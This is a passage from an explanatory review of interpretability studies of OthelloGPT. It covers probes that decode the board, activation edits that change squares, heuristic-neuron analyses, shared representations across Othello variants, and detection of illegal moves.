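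The table also suggests that the new labels weren't just easier to predict. If they were, accuracy should have risen about as much for disc placement as for the activations, but it rose by 0.040 for disc placement and by 0.241 for the activations. A linear probe also can't work out chains of flips from separate records of the moves, so the network must have computed most of those flips itself.

A nonlinear probe for absolute colours scored 0.892, against 0.80 for the best predictor based on disc placement, which is 45 per cent of the possible improvement over that predictor. Garg used fewer training positions than the original studies, so these probe scores are probably too low. Garg also notes that adding rough guesses about flips would raise the baseline.

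### Editing one square

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations to change the state of one square. To change a white disc on E6 to black, for example, they adjusted the activations at the latest move, step by step, until the nonlinear probe classified E6 as black. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers still draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one case, the probe showed the disc changing back in the next layer. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one to the last, and starting at layer 4 worked best.

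They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed N legal moves, they took the N squares the network rated most probable and counted every illegal square on that list and every legal square missing from it. Without the edit, the network's predictions fit the original board, so some are wrong for the edited one.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the test by adding a linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. They also edited positions after move 30 separately, and tried subtracting a direction that marks discs as having just changed colour. The table gives the average number of errors per position:

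| Edit | Without the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nonlinear probe, boards that no legal game reaches | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear direction, disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear direction, disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Linear direction, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| "Just flipped" direction subtracted | 1.69 | 0.49 |

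The two lists of squares have the same length, so each illegal square on the network's list takes the place of a legal one and adds two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per position therefore means that at most 6 per cent of the edited positions had any mistake.

This is much stronger evidence than a change in the output alone. The edits targeted only the probe's reading of one square and used no information about which moves would become legal, unlike in distributed alignment search. When a disc changes owner, the newly legal moves are on other squares, so an edit that only made the network more likely to predict the edited square would not produce them.

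The unreachable boards also rule out the explanation that the network learned which replies usually follow a given board. No sequence of legal moves leads to these boards, so they never occurred in training, and the network has to apply something like the rules to them.

Both studies compared their edits with no edit, not with random changes of equal size. The missing comparison matters less here than it would for a yes-or-no answer, because a random change would hardly ever produce the exact set of legal moves for the edited board. The edits don't show where the network reads the board, because they covered many layers at once. Nanda and colleagues found that editing too few layers often failed to change the predictions.

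### A board built from local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the network probably combines many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, whereas a person replaying a game applies the same flipping rule everywhere. They can't exclude that the network also uses a general procedure.

One neuron in an early layer fires when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who moved. The neuron responds to whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not to who owns them, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the encoding.

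Other neurons detect the line patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square next to two of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. There are 1,036 of these patterns, and Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect 75.2 per cent of them almost perfectly.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees that predict a neuron's activity from at most four questions about the position. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7.

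They then tested whether these neurons affect the moves. For each square, they chose one line pattern that makes it legal and switched off the matching neurons. Outside the middle of the board, the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 7.9 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons clearly matter, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow such local rules.

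Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post question whether a collection of local rules is an alternative to an algorithm. A program that checked every square at once would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks, even if a short description could generate all of them. A transformer also can't update the last finished board, as a person would, because by the layer where it could read the finished boards from earlier moves, it should already have finished the current one. It has to work from partial results, and rules that are usually right may be a sensible way to do that.

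The objection challenges the claim that the network has one general procedure for the whole board. It doesn't affect the first two, weaker claims, that a probe can decode the board and that training added the effect of the flips. Singh and colleagues' results even depend on the board, because their trees take the state of each square as input and explain many of the neurons that promote legal moves.

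The board may not explain all of the network's performance. If the network always computed the board before the moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct moves often appeared first, and did so more often towards the end of the game. This was still true when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares needed to establish which moves are legal. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could often be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed its moves at this stage, which suggests that it uses the board alongside such shortcuts.

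A network trained on different games may rely on the board much less. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and others on a version trained on championship games. That version could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

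Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict moves almost perfectly, and probes can decode the board from it almost perfectly, while it is probably memorising patterns in its training data. But the championship network of Li and colleagues was not near-perfect on either measure. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and the nonlinear probes' error never fell below 9.4 per cent.

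In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) calls this kind of competence "fractured understanding", in which a network tracks real regularities, but through many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles.

### Shared structure across squares and games

Even if the network computes the board through local rules, it may store the result in a common format. Chawla and colleagues tested this by training networks on both ordinary Othello and a variant of it. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs it traps. In another, trapped discs disappear and the rule for legal moves is different.

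In the other game, editing the board with the probe directions for ordinary Othello worked nearly as well as editing it with the game's own directions. This held even for the variant in which trapped discs disappear, where the two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. The network's representation of "this square is mine" therefore has much the same effect on its predictions in both games.

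In a third experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the tokens for the squares scrambled. The two sets of directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set to best match the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way, so the network had learned the same structure for both vocabularies.

These results concern how the network encodes a board, not how it computes one. The variants could also help researchers study the computation, by supplying labels for the alternative-rules control. Researchers could probe a network trained only on ordinary Othello for the board that the same moves would produce under the other flipping rule.

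Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for shared structure within a single game. An ordinary linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Their probe instead learns a vector *r* for each square and a vector *f* for each state, and scores a combination as

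*r*ᵀB*f*,

where B is a matrix that the probe computes from the activations. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Edits based on it brought the errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. But Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths for each edit in each test position, which gave every edit many chances to succeed.

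The saving in weights is less impressive than it looks. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so two directions per square are enough for three states, and any linear probe for this board needs only 65,536 weights. If each square's vector has 64 numbers and each state's has two, the new probe can reproduce any set of linear probes from any network.

The better evidence for shared structure is that 52 numbers per square were also enough, and that the square vectors form a surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible. The surface still needs a control, because Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the board's grid in the weights of probes trained on a random network. Some of this geometry may therefore come from the game rather than from what the network learned.

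### When a move breaks the rules

Cao and colleagues added illegal moves to games and examined the network's activations. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds apart.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It compares how far the activations shift between consecutive moves before and after a suspected violation. The detector separated illegal from legal moves with an AUC of about 0.68, or about 0.75 when applied to features from the best of eight sparse autoencoders. They did not edit the activations, so these results show that violations can be detected from the activations, but not that the network uses this information.

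The network's errors could reveal more about how it uses the board. Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. Nanda and colleagues' board probes also become less accurate late in the game. Both trends fit the idea that errors in the network's internal board cause illegal moves, but the late game may just be harder for both the network and the probe.

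A player with no legal move has to pass, and the move list doesn't show passes. If the network distinguished "mine" from "yours" only by counting moves, it would swap the two after a single pass, and many of its predictions would be illegal. Garg found that its top prediction was legal 98.67 per cent of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94 per cent overall, so the network evidently infers most passes from the earlier moves. The remaining illegal predictions would be a good test of the board hypothesis, because researchers could check whether each one would be legal on the board that the probe decodes, or for the other player.
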